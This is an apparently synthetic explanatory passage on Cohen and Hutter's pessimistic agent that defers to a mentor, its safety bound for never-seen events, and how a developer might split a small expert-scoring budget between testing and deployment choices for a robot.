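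To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs. It calculates the value of letting the mentor act in that world and subtracts the worst-case value of its own plan. The mentor acts instead if the difference is larger than a random positive number, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.8, the agent's worst-case value is 0.3 and the random number is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks 25% of the time.

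This rule uses posterior sampling for exploration, which the mentor carries out. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero.

They also prove a safety result about events that have never happened. Let w be the initial probability of a model that matches the real world exactly, except that reward is zero forever once the event occurs. The chance that the agent causes the event before the mentor does is at most (1 − p)/w. The proof works because the agent's data can't rule out this model until the event happens. If p is high enough, the agent keeps considering the model, so any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

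The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01, then p = 0.99 gives no protection, and limiting the risk to 1% requires p = 0.9999. The agent will probably also never take an action that the mentor would never take. It can outperform the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions, but if no expert ever demonstrates method C, it will not discover C.

The agent is theoretical, and running it is feasible only with very simple sets of models. The results also set no limit on how many times the agent asks for help before it stops needing it. Cohen and Hutter point out that no such regret bound is possible in general environments, because one mistake can trap an agent permanently.

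### Dividing a small expert budget

When the expert has time for only a few more scores, the developer should use optimism to choose what to test and pessimism to choose what to deploy. In the plate example, C has the highest upper bound. If C's true value is 0.80 and its new scores average 0.80 too, 28 of them are enough to raise its lower bound above A's 0.535. The robot can then switch to C and gain 0.20 per attempt. If the expert divides the 28 scores equally among the three methods, C's lower bound reaches only about 0.42 and the robot stays with A.

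The size of the budget also determines which improvements are worth looking for. After G scores on a previously untested option, the width of its confidence interval is

√(log(K/δ)/(2G)).

With three options and δ = 0.1, this width is 0.18 for 50 scores, 0.09 for 200 and 0.04 for 1,000. The pessimistic rule replaces the current choice only if the new option's average exceeds the current choice's lower bound by more than this width. An expert with 50 scores to give should therefore test one option that might be much better, because dividing the scores among several slightly better options would probably not change the choice.

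A developer who trains a neural policy should also reserve some scores for the policy's own behaviour. Exploration based on ensemble spread will miss an error that every member shares, but a few of these scores can reveal the error if it is large. If the predicted value is 0.8 and the true value is 0.3, the chance that five scores average 0.8 or more is at most 8%. Smaller errors take many more scores to detect.

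If each test is dangerous, the expert may have to operate the robot as well as score it, so the same hours must cover demonstrations and requests for help. If the developer uses all those hours for exploration, the robot will have nobody to ask when it meets an unfamiliar situation. Cohen and Hutter's results don't determine how many hours to reserve, so the robot also needs a safe default, such as stopping the arm, for when the expert is unavailable.
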